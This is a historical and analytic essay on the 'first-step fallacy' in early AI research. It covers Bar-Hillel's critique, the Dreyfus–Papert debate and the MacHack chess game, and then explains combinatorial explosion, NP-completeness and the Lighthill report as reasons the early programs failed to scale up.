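Bar-Hillel later generalised from translation to whether computers could match human intelligence. Gil Press, in Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), paraphrases his thesis that the distance between not doing a thing at all and doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance between doing it badly and doing it correctly. Bar-Hillel added that when a computer does something nobody had thought it could do, even badly, many people conclude that further technical development will make it perform flawlessly, and that they need only be patient.

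The thesis is about tasks, and the addition is about the people watching. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a team takes four years to write a program that translates 80 per cent of sentences properly, and somebody forecasts that the rest will take one more year. If the distance thesis holds for translation, the forecast is badly wrong. If the team does finish in a year, the thesis was false in this case, but the forecaster was still only lucky, because the first 80 per cent of the sentences revealed little about the other 20. A person who expects the last part to take by far the longest can believe in eventual success without misreading the evidence.

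Bar-Hillel's evidence for the claim about tasks came mainly from one field, so it gives little support for the word "usually". Samuel's checkers program fits the claim, since most of what its weighted sum learned from master games came from the first 10,000 moves. The pattern is also to be expected because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, and the remaining ones are harder on average. But the distance has no fixed unit, and it depends on what counts as doing the task correctly. Masterman shortened the distance between doing translation badly and doing it well by asking for reasonably idiomatic translation instead of high quality.

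The thesis also does not imply that anything is impossible, since a gap that takes decades to close can still be closed. Bar-Hillel's claim that a few per cent of translation lay beyond every conceivable effort was separate, and it depended on his argument about the encyclopedia.

At a conference in Las Vegas in December 1965, Bar-Hillel gave another reason why an early success might not be progress toward the goal. The talk is in Wayne State University's *Proceedings of the Conference on Computer-Related Semantic Analysis*. Linguists who wanted computers to analyse meaning had concentrated on synonymy, or sameness of meaning, and on dictionaries. But anyone who understands "is warmer than" knows that if the soup is warmer than the tea and the tea is warmer than the milk, the soup must be warmer than the milk, a rule that no dictionary entry for "warm" contains.

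He also pointed out that synonymy holds in both directions, while many relations of meaning hold in only one: every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. A program could find all the synonyms from a complete list of these one-way relations, by looking for words that include each other, but it could not work out that dogs are animals from a complete list of synonyms. Researchers who finished the list of synonyms would have reached a real goal, but they would have to start again for most of what they wanted.

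Herbert Rubenstein, a Harvard researcher, defended the use of sub-goals, as long as people chose them so that each result could be added to the next. Bar-Hillel agreed, but said that many of his colleagues had come to think of synonymy as nearly the whole problem. He expected them to call his view pessimistic, and told them, "I am not pessimistic, I am realistic." The list of observers includes Daniel Bobrow, who had finished STUDENT the year before, and Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT.

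### MacHack and the first seven moves

Papert and Bar-Hillel both spoke at the first annual symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics, on 26 and 27 October 1967. The account of what happened comes from Press, who does not give his source. He mentions what Bar-Hillel "later observed", so he may have relied on Bar-Hillel's own recollections.

Papert spoke first and told two stories. In one, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède advised new teachers to spend three months in a circus, because a trainer who fails to teach a lion a trick can blame only himself. Papert concluded that anyone who could not program a computer to do a task within a year or two should not blame the computer. The other story was about MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Papert said it played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. He said Greenblatt had succeeded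 by "taming" the machine, having given up the old idea of making it learn from its mistakes.

Bar-Hillel had planned to illustrate the first-step fallacy with chess. He argued the next day that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, one cannot infer that it will play the rest well. He added that, judging by what Papert had reported, he seemed to have been wrong. He was sorry about his blunder and glad that a computer had done better than he expected.

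Bar-Hillel conceded more than he had to. If Papert was right, Bar-Hillel had overestimated how far chess programs still were from playing a decent game. But his example was about inferring a good game from seven good first moves, and that inference is weak whether or not some program plays well. The first moves are the best-known part of chess, so a program can play them from a stored list. Once the list runs out, it has to find its moves some other way.

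Bar-Hillel later went to MIT and played against the program. It made its opening moves by the book, each within a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played something that experts would not recommend. The program took about a minute and a half and replied with such a bad move that he was clearly going to win. The change in speed suggests that it had been looking up its moves until then and now had to calculate.

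The game illustrated his example well, since the good opening didn't predict the play that followed. It was much weaker evidence against Papert, because people with two years' experience also blunder in unfamiliar positions, a single game can't establish how strong a player is, and the same program beat Dreyfus.

Bar-Hillel concluded that the talk of taming was bunk, and that if anyone had been tamed, it was Greenblatt, who had learned from the program's failures to write better programs. At the symposium he had already answered the circus story with one of his own, about a student of Claparède's who tries to teach chess to lions. He makes no progress, blames only himself and decides to try the harder task of teaching them to hold an intelligent conversation. On the last night he asks to stay in the cage, and nobody hears from him again. The joke makes a fair point against Papert, because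 a failure can be due to the pupil's abilities as well as the teacher's skill. But Bar-Hillel did not claim to know that computers were like lions. He said that nobody knew what enables people to converse, and that if somebody found out, it might be possible to build a machine that did it, at considerable cost.

### Where the phrase comes from

Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy in the 1960s. The name does not appear in Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument about the "pen", his 1962 essay or his 1965 talk, although all three criticise the same kind of reasoning. The closest earlier wording is his 1958 remark to McCarthy, but there he doubted that McCarthy had taken a first step at all, whereas the fallacy begins with a real first step.

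Forbes attributes the phrase "the fallacy of the first step" to Bar-Hillel and connects the idea with his talk of October 1967. No one has tied the phrase to an earlier occasion, but the evidence for this one is a column written 56 years later, and he may well have used the phrase before the talk. The reasoning behind it was older, since Bull, Africa and Teichroew had described the 80% fallacy in 1955, before the Logic Theorist had proved a theorem.

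## Dreyfus's critique and Papert's reply

Hubert Dreyfus extended Bar-Hillel's warning from machine translation to all of AI and tried to explain why the early successes had come so easily. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, and according to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964 and turned it into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, dated December 1965.

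Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, where Papert worked on AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry memo marked as a draft, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of mixing up three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs had already achieved.

### Success and stagnation

Dreyfus surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition (identifying things such as printed letters). He described early success on simple tasks, or low-quality work on complex ones, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. For games and problem solving, he relied on the early chess programs, the General Problem Solver and Gelernter's geometry prover. In translation, Anthony Oettinger had produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five government agencies had spent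 about 16 million dollars on research over the next ten years. Oettinger had since called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim", and the Harvard Computation Laboratory had dropped its work on Russian.

Pattern recognition fits this account badly, because Dreyfus admitted that the field had had no simple early successes. He found instead that researchers kept pushing back the date when they expected success. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a machine that could read a whole printed page within about two years. In 1959 the best estimates Bar-Hillel knew of were about five years. In 1963 Oettinger wrote that for the foreseeable future print readers would handle only very uniform material, such as typewriting.

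Papert replied that Dreyfus saw stagnation because he had read mostly old papers. Many of Dreyfus's examples came from the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, and the latest chess result he mentioned was a child's victory over a program in 1960. Papert said that leaving out the last ten years might be acceptable in a history of physics, but not in a history of AI, which had begun only in the early 1950s.

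Papert also argued that a maturing field produces fewer spectacular machines. The first aviation researchers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while a later metallurgist could make an important contribution without being able to build one. In 1967 Dreyfus had complained that an MIT robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that its makers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easy to write and change. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, though Papert thought this improvement as unimportant as the original delay. Several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by 1968, and the hard part was making them cheaper than human typists.

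These replies show that Dreyfus could not tell a stalled field from one whose work had become harder for outsiders to see. But on Papert's account, almost any lack of visible results could pass for maturity, and Dreyfus was checking forecasts of visible results. Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that deadline had passed unmet two months before the date on Papert's memo. Dreyfus measured the field only against its own researchers' expectations, which was a fair way to judge their forecasts even if it was a poor way to judge their research.

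Papert's best point was that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed had taken less effort than developing a new programming language, so their failures were weak evidence of what a large project might do. He thought intelligence came from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, and that a truly intelligent system would therefore have to be big. He believed the main obstacles to building even a mildly intelligent robot were shortages of money and talented people.

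This argument also weakens the case for optimism. If the failure of one programmer's small experiment doesn't matter, its success can't tell us much about general intelligence either. Papert came close to saying so when he wrote that a program that does just one thing well is at best like an "idiot savant". He defended early successes only as indications of how to go forward, which is much more modest than Simon's claim that moderate extrapolation would be enough. He gave no evidence that adding knowledge would work, and in the same year Minsky acknowledged that existing programs would bog down as their stores of information grew.

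### Dreyfus's use of his sources

Papert also checked Dreyfus's quotations, and several of his corrections hold up. For example, Dreyfus quoted Norbert Wiener's claim that chess machines could follow the textbooks into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, where Wiener said that when the machines go wrong, they "go very wrong and commit absurdities".

The charge that Simon had hidden the difficulties of computer chess was also unfair. The "program" in the 1962 article on checkmating combinations was, by Papert's account, a set of rules for people to follow, and the article mentioned four times that it considered only checks. Four months later, Newell described the existing chess programs in print as "mediocre". Dreyfus quoted this three pages after accusing the three men of silence.

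Papert also gave a different origin for the elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which Ashby had credited to Gelernter's program. He said it came from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, where Minsky proposed some rules for proving theorems and people tried them out by hand before anyone had written a program. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". Papert added that Gelernter did not mention the theorem in his papers. If this is right, Ashby and Dreyfus were arguing over how much credit a machine deserved for a proof that people had worked out by hand.

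The forecasts went unfulfilled, even if Dreyfus documented his complaint about them badly. But the poor documentation is a reason to check his accounts of the early programs before relying on them.

### The man in the tree

Dreyfus answered Feigenbaum and Feldman's definition of progress with the best-known image in his paper, a man climbing a tree who thinks he is on his way to the moon. Each branch does bring the man nearer the moon, but the tree will end, and nothing he learns about branches will help him travel through space. Dreyfus suggested that he would do better to come down and work on something that looks less like progress, such as fire and the wheel.

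Dreyfus then asked whether the difficulties in AI lay on a continuum, like the growing difficulty of adding speed near the speed of light, or whether researchers faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. The choice was loaded, because nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, so the goal is out of reach in both comparisons. He left out the ordinary case in which the work gets harder but people still finish it, as when a mountain gets steeper toward the top.

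The image of climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that someone can get closer to a goal without having any way to reach it, but it can't show that AI was in this position. We laugh at the climber because we know how far away the moon is and how tall trees grow, and nobody had comparable knowledge about intelligence. For the comparison to apply to AI, Dreyfus needed an independent reason to think that programs would stop improving before they reached intelligence.

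Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy is more revealing, because it involves an early success that misled people about their method even though their goal was achievable. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus.

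### The undefended rook

Dreyfus's reason for expecting a discontinuity came from chess. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud while choosing a move. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". He then worked out that if he pushed a pawn and the bishop retreated, he could give check with his queen and capture the rook.

Dreyfus called the first part of this "zeroing in". The rook caught the player's attention before he began to calculate. He didn't report checking the enemy pieces one by one to find an undefended one. Dreyfus called the second part "counting out", which means going through possible moves and replies one by one, as search programs do.

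Dreyfus did not think the player had been counting out unconsciously. If unconscious counting was quick and accurate enough to find the rook, he argued, it should have carried on until it found the best move. If it wasn't good enough for that, the player would have had no reason to switch to a slow, conscious version of the same process. Dreyfus proposed instead that people are dimly aware of far more than they attend to, and that this "fringe" affects how things look to them. Someone who knows a house sees its front as thicker than a façade because he is marginally aware of the rooms behind it. In the same way, cues from all over the board can make one area look promising or dangerous.

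Dreyfus thought this explained the whole history. Programs succeeded early in games, or parts of games, where counting out was feasible, but failed where a player needs a sense of the whole board to avoid an exponentially growing search.

The protocol is suggestive evidence about people. Dreyfus's argument against unconscious counting is weaker, because it overlooks the possibility that a fast, rough process picks out a few candidates and a slower one checks them. Papert observed that chess programs already divided the work somewhat like this. A plausible move generator chose which legal moves to consider, and the tree search then explored them.

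The rook is also a poor example of something a machine can't do. Dreyfus said the player could not have checked each piece in turn, and he cited an estimate that people consider fewer than 100 positions when they choose a move. But that estimate counts the board positions a player imagines, and nobody has to imagine a move to see whether a rook is defended. The opponent has at most 16 pieces, each with at most 15 possible defenders, so a program can find any undefended piece with at most 240 simple checks. It is harder for the program to recognise which of the many features it could check will matter in a particular game.

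Dreyfus had better evidence for this harder problem in the planning method that Newell, Shaw and Simon had devised for logic puzzles. The puzzles allowed 12 operations. The planner first ignored the ones that made only small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", and solved a simplified version of the problem. It then used that solution as an outline for solving the original. This saved a lot of search, but the three men had classified eight operations as essential and four as inessential before the program began. Dreyfus argued that they, rather than the program, had supplied the insight.

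The same thing had happened with the features in Samuel's checkers player and the relations in ANALOGY. The pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser also complained that a machine could get an adequate set of features only from a human programmer. A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler was already a partial exception, because it generated and evaluated its own ways of distinguishing patterns. Dreyfus conceded that the problem was therefore "partially soluble", though he noted that the program recognised only five letters.

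### Where the boundary was supposed to be

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas, which he thought researchers had wrongly placed on one scale.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning pairs of nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Everyday, non-formal activity | Understanding ordinary language, guessing riddles | None |
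| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, the logic that Wang's program handled | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, undecidable mathematics | Slight |

Dreyfus had the most trouble with his distinction between checkers and chess. He wrote that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves", while in chess the tree of possibilities is too large. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves at each turn, fewer than his own estimate of seven, a computer would take years or centuries to complete such a search. With seven moves there are about 80,000 trillion sequences of 20, and a computer that examined a million a second would need about 2,500 years. Dreyfus had probably misunderstood Samuel's program, which normally looked only a few moves ahead and stopped at 20 even when captures were pending.

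Chess and checkers differ in degree. Papert put the average number of legal moves in chess at about 30. Checkers has fewer, so a computer that can examine every sequence of six moves in chess can look about ten moves ahead in checkers. Dreyfus had allowed that the difference "need not be absolute" but said that in practice it amounted to a difference in kind. Dreyfus was partly right, since without any pruning a computer a thousand times faster would see only two moves further in chess. But a practical boundary moves whenever somebody builds a faster machine or finds a better way to prune, and Papert was right that Dreyfus had no grounds for saying where it would stop.

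### From "proves little" to "cannot"

Dreyfus argued that the early successes are poor evidence that continuing the same work will lead to general intelligence. He also argued that digital computers can't achieve it at all. Readers easily confuse these two theses.

The weaker thesis requires only that the successful programs worked on tasks that suited them, and that nobody had shown the remaining tasks to be of the same kind. Someone can accept it and still expect intelligent machines, perhaps through methods nobody has thought of yet. Two-thirds of the way through his paper, Dreyfus said that his arguments so far did not show the task to be hopeless. They had removed only one particular reason for hope, the assumption that people also think in separate, definite steps. He added that only experiments could determine how far faster machines and clever heuristics would go.

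To reach the stronger thesis, he had to add at least three premises:

- People don't solve certain problems by any sequence of definite steps.
- No sequence of definite steps could produce equally good results in some other way.
- This is a permanent limit, which better programs and larger computers cannot remove.

The second premise matters most. An aeroplane doesn't flap its wings, and Wang's logic program outperformed the Logic Theorist without proving theorems as people do. Dreyfus recognised this gap in his case and tried to fill it with arguments about the information a computer can receive.

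One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on horses. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But the winner may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and the list of things that might matter is endless. A program that tries to examine them all will never finish. If it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

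Papert answered that people also leave things out and lose bets because of it. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy" because Dreyfus proved that a machine can't be infallible, then took this as proof that it can't match an ordinary person. Papert's reply refutes the argument as a proof, but it leaves open how a good gambler thinks of the quarrel on the one day when it matters. This was Bar-Hillel's problem about relevant facts again. Dreyfus said that people keep an infinity of facts on the fringe of consciousness, but this names the ability without explaining it.

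Dreyfus also argued that meaning and context depend on each other. To know what a word means, a reader may need the rest of the sentence, whose meaning may depend on that word. He saw the same circularity in chess, where whether a piece is in danger depends on things such as a possible forced mate, which depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He thought people escaped this circularity by leaving terms a little vague, which a digital computer "by definition" could not do.

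Papert replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be found before the other, yet a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the process ends at 0, whose factorial is 1. Samuel's program had scored checkers positions in a similar way.

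On this point Papert was clearly right. Circular dependence doesn't make a computation impossible, and Dreyfus had taken his own inability to imagine a procedure as proof that none existed. Papert called this the "unthinkable fallacy". He found another case of it in Dreyfus's claim that a machine could not see a line drawing of a transparent cube first as facing one way and then the other. Adolfo Guzman had written a program at MIT that combined ambiguous local features of a drawing into whole three-dimensional objects, and Papert said it would be trivial to make the program switch between the two views of the cube.

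But solving two equations doesn't show that a program can interpret a page of English, for which nobody can write down the equations. Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in speech, vision and language. He had shown that Dreyfus's argument for a permanent barrier was bad, but it would have been much harder to show that researchers were about to overcome the difficulty.

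### The game against MacHack

The quarrel is best remembered for a chess game that Papert arranged in 1967 between Dreyfus and Greenblatt's program MacHack. MacHack beat Dreyfus soundly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with only a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper as comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. The full sentence supports him, since it begins with "Still" and goes on to say that the world championship Simon had forecast was only two years away. He had not written that a computer could never play amateur chess, or that none would ever beat him. He had even granted that the objection to a machine's playing perfect chess was "only a practical" one, since the game is finite and a computer could in principle calculate all of it. But his statement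 was a little too strong, because he had quoted Newell, Shaw and Simon's description of two games by Bernstein's program as "passable amateur games".

Dreyfus could not claim that he had only stated facts, because his paper also made predictions. Its summary says that significant developments in the areas where he expected trouble, including chess, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and its conclusion says that "the boundary is near". Papert argued that if the chess program MacHack was a significant development, the prediction was wrong, and perhaps the method behind it was too. If MacHack wasn't significant because it had not won the world championship, Papert continued, then "near" could mean somewhere beyond the ability of most human players, and Dreyfus had no reason to call optimistic researchers deluded.

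The dilemma is a good one. MacHack ran on an ordinary digital computer, and Papert described its play as creditable tournament chess. Dreyfus had all the human abilities he said were indispensable, and he still lost to it. Although one game can't measure a program's strength, it is enough to refute the claim that a digital computer must lose to anyone who can zero in.

It has no such bearing on the weaker thesis. Better chess play is progress in chess, but Dreyfus had asked whether it is also progress toward understanding a story or running a household. Papert knew this, and wrote that none of his examples were meant to impress readers with how intelligent any program was.

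### The later books and the 2012 essay

Dreyfus enlarged the paper into *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that small initial successes had led to overconfidence and noted that the book gave many instances. The paper had attacked one assumption about thinking in definite steps, but the book distinguished four: that the brain works like a set of on-off switches, that the mind applies rules to separate pieces of information, that all knowledge can be expressed in such rules, and that the world consists of independent facts. This made it easier to see that arguing that computers must fail requires taking a position on at least some of these assumptions, while criticizing the early forecasts does not.

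Revised editions followed in 1979 and 1992. By the second, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) thought that symbolic AI was over and that his side had won the argument. Another approach had become prominent by then. An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasts the researchers who manipulated symbols with those who tried to simulate the interactions of neurons. The first group took problem solving as the model of intelligence and used logic, while the second took learning as the model and used statistics.

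This contrast affects what the stronger thesis can mean, because researchers usually simulate networks of neurons on digital computers. In 1965 Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. If simplified networks could do the job, the obstacle would have been the use of explicit symbols and rules. The paper's summary would then have been more mistaken about the obstacle than its title, because the summary called for an entirely different sort of computer.

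Almost half a century after the RAND paper, Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, called the error the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel, and traced it through the later history of AI. He drew on the literature of projects including Japan's "fifth generation" computers, which Feigenbaum promoted in the 1980s; Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by storing vast numbers of everyday facts; and the robots of Rodney Brooks, who had started from insect-like machines and published an article called "From earwigs to humans". Dreyfus ended with people who were waiting for the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own, and hoped to escape death by turning themselves into information.

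These projects had little in common technically. Brooks had rejected the kind of stored descriptions that Lenat was collecting by the million. Dreyfus objected to the pattern of inference they shared, and wrote that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in". His earlier comparison had been with reaching the moon, but he now used the sky, arguing that climbing a hill gives nobody any assurance of reaching the sky by continuing.

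The essay's abstract states the weaker thesis well when it says that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting ultimate success. A few lines later it says that there is "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI" or that AI is even possible, which doesn't follow from the fallacy. Showing that a first step doesn't guarantee the last refutes one argument for eventual success, but other arguments may be better. The failure of several projects is some evidence that the goal is hard, but if Dreyfus treated it as strong evidence of impossibility, he would be making the same kind of leap in the opposite direction.

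## Why the early programs did not scale up

Dreyfus blamed the slowdown on a human ability that he thought no digital computer could have. Other explanations need no theory of the human mind. Searches may have grown too fast, programs may have lacked knowledge, researchers may have picked favourable problems, or the computers may have been too weak. The choice matters for forecasting because these explanations have different implications for when progress will stop and whether there will be any warning.

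### What a faster computer adds

Suppose a program has ten options at each step, and its computer can examine a million paths in the time available. It can search six steps ahead, because 10<sup>6</sup> is a million. A computer 1,000 times faster can examine a billion paths, so the program can search nine steps ahead. The speedup adds only three steps, whether the solution is ten steps long or a hundred. In general, a computer *s* times faster adds log *s* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the branching factor, the number of options at each step. If heuristics cut the options from ten to three, the same speedup adds about six steps.

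A heuristic that cuts the number of options at each step can help far more than a faster computer. Ten steps with ten options each make ten billion paths, while ten steps with three options each make 59,049. Without the heuristic, a computer would have to be about 170,000 times faster to search them all in the same time. But 21 steps with three options each again make more than ten billion paths, so the heuristic roughly doubles the length of the solutions the program can find, and longer ones remain out of reach.

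Rough figures for Gelernter's geometry prover show the same thing. If each stage of a proof produces 1,000 subgoals, a computer 1,000 times faster can search only one stage deeper in the same time. If the prover uses the diagram to reject all but five of those subgoals, the faster computer can search about four stages deeper.

If the combinatorial explosion is the main obstacle, progress slows predictably. Suppose computers double in speed every two years. They then become ten times faster about every seven years, which lets a program with ten options at each step search one step further. Anyone who has measured the program's running times can work this out in advance. People who only count solved problems are more likely to be misled. A program that can search six steps ahead may solve nearly every exercise in a chapter where the answers take five or six steps, and almost none in a later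 chapter where they take 15.

### What NP-completeness proves

Wang had proved all of the Logic Theorist's theorems in minutes without any guessing, so it was reasonable to hope that a clever enough procedure might avoid the search altogether. Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) gave a strong reason to doubt that any procedure could do so in general, even for the simple logic that Wang's first program handled.

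Cook considered problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as completing a jigsaw puzzle or finding a short proof, which a reader can check line by line. One such problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether each letter in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(P or Q) and not-P" is satisfiable because it is true when P is false and Q is true. Satisfiability is closely connected to theorem proving, because an expression is a theorem of the propositional calculus exactly when no choice of true or false for its letters makes its negation true.

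A truth table settles the question, but the number of rows doubles with each new letter. Five letters need 32 rows, and fifty need more than a quadrillion, which a computer checking a million rows a second would take about 36 years to get through. Computer scientists call a procedure fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as the cube, which is only 125,000 for a length of 50.

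Cook showed that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into a satisfiability problem without becoming much longer. A fast procedure for satisfiability would therefore solve all of them fast. In 1972 Richard Karp's *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* showed that 21 well-known problems have the same property, including packing a knapsack and finding a route that visits every point of a network once. Such problems are called NP-complete. A fast procedure for any one of them would give a fast procedure for them all, and researchers in several of these fields had already looked hard for one. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

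Even if they are right, NP-completeness limits practical programs less than it may seem, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem as it gets larger. The theorems in *Principia* have few letters, and Wang's program proved them easily. Engineers who check chip designs now settle formulas with many thousands of letters, because their programs can exploit the structure of those formulas. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out good approximate solutions, such as a delivery route slightly longer than the shortest one. Nor does it apply directly to chess on an ordinary board, since the board never gets bigger.

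Complexity theory can't support Dreyfus's stronger claim, because its limits apply to people as much as to machines. If people can read a page of English, either the page is not one of the hard cases or they are settling for an imperfect answer, and in principle a program could do the same. The theory does undermine the hope of a single general method that is fast on every problem.

### The Lighthill report

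The combinatorial explosion became a public policy issue in Britain, where the Science Research Council had to decide how much AI research to fund. The council asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) approved of work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included puzzle-solving and game-playing programs.

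He singled out one general cause for the field's disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the 'combinatorial explosion'". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had been "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also described a form of it that depends more on how much a program knows than on the length of a solution. As a store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. For example, 100 facts make 161,700 groups of three, while 1,000 facts make about 166 million, roughly 1,000 times as many.

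Lighthill applied this argument to Terry Winograd's program, which had recently impressed the field by holding a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. A large computer was barely enough for a slow conversation, and he thought the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose extending the program to a much wider subject. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

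The council published the survey in 1973 with several replies, which are reproduced in the web edition, *Lighthill 1973 Report*. N. S. Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that the subject would be dull if blind search were enough. He thought nobody could yet tell how far good heuristics would limit the explosion in programs with a great deal of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's doubts on this point "almost an act of faith". In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy agreed that the field had recognised the problem "from the beginning", but admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

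Lighthill's critics were right that researchers already knew exhaustive search was hopeless. Newell, Shaw and Simon had compared their program with it in 1957 to show this. But knowing about the obstacle did not give researchers a way round it, and Lighthill had a second argument that was harder to answer. He said programs succeeded only when their makers had built in a large amount of detailed human knowledge about one kind of problem. He took this as a serious setback for AI, since the intelligence had come from the programmer.

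Sutherland replied that it doesn't matter scientifically where a heuristic comes from, because learning how to express and use heuristics is part of the research. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't support the forecasts, because if people have to supply new heuristics for every task, we can infer little from a success in checkers about when a program will manage something else. Sutherland conceded that there was no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly sided with Lighthill, pointed out that the dispute depended on whether there are general principles for applying heuristics. He knew of one theorem of this kind and doubted that there was much more to find.

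McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, debated with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. The BBC showed the debate in 1973, and AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) preserves the programme. In his notes for the event, *OUTLINE OF DEBATE PRESENTATION* (1973), McCarthy asked why anyone should declare the field a failure after only 25 years.

### The facts that toy problems leave out

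Knowledge can shrink a search as well as enlarge it. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and argued that stored knowledge was their main weapon against it. One of his examples was McCarthy's puzzle about a checkerboard with two opposite corner squares removed, which leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the board.

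A program that tries out arrangements will search through an enormous number of them without finding one that works. A person who thinks of the colours can see at once that none exists. Removing two opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one of each. A program that stored this fact along with 10,000 others about boards and dominoes would still need some way to select it. Lighthill was describing facts that a program may combine freely, whereas Michie was describing facts that a program can apply at the right time. This difference did not show in toy problems, because the programmer put in only the relevant facts.

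Michie's colleague Robin Popplestone devised a problem that shows how quickly the extra facts accumulate. A robot that cannot see or feel is in a world with two places, "here" and "there". It can go to either place, let go of whatever it is holding, or pick up a random object from where it is. Everything that starts out "here" is red, and the robot has to get a red object to "there". It can do this by letting go of whatever it is holding, going to "here", picking up an object and going to "there".

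To deduce this plan by formal logic, the program needs statements of what each action changes and of everything it leaves unchanged. Without the second kind, called frame axioms, it can't rule out that an object turns blue when the robot moves, or that letting go of one object sends another to the other place. Three actions and ten facts could require up to 30 frame axioms, and 100 actions and 1,000 facts up to 100,000. According to Michie, frame axioms made automatic deduction intractable even in Popplestone's tiny world.

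The problem was worse for language. Michie borrowed an example from Winograd in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. The word "they" refers to the councilmen if the reason given is that "they feared violence", but to the women if it is that "they advocated revolution". Michie thought that resolving such cases in any text could require anything its writer knew. Bar-Hillel had reached much the same view in 1960, though, unlike Michie, he was not an enthusiast for AI.

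A forecaster gets much less warning of missing knowledge than of combinatorial explosion. STUDENT's running times would not have revealed that it read "times" as multiplication in "the number of times I went to the movies". It could have quickly solved every algebra problem in a textbook and still failed on the first sentence from outside the book.

McCarthy thought some of the early forecasts had gone wrong by relying too much on general schemes. He said that from time to time somebody invents such a scheme, like that of the General Problem Solver, and believes that a person need only supply the facts about each subject. If these schemes had been adequate, he wrote, the predicted goals might have been achieved. But he said that even for a quite limited subject it was often difficult to decide how to represent the facts effectively, and that nobody yet had a fully general way to do it.

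### A biased sample of problems

The programs failed on other tasks because they lacked the knowledge those tasks required. Many people were surprised by this, and the reason seems to have more to do with how researchers chose their problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use intelligence for 100 kinds of task and that the methods of 1960 suit ten of them. Researchers sensibly start with those ten and succeed at nine. Their published success rate is then 90 per cent, although the methods would work on perhaps nine or ten per cent of all the tasks. Doing the same ten tasks faster or more thoroughly would not correct this overestimate. Somebody would have to try the methods on tasks chosen for reasons other than how well they suit the methods.

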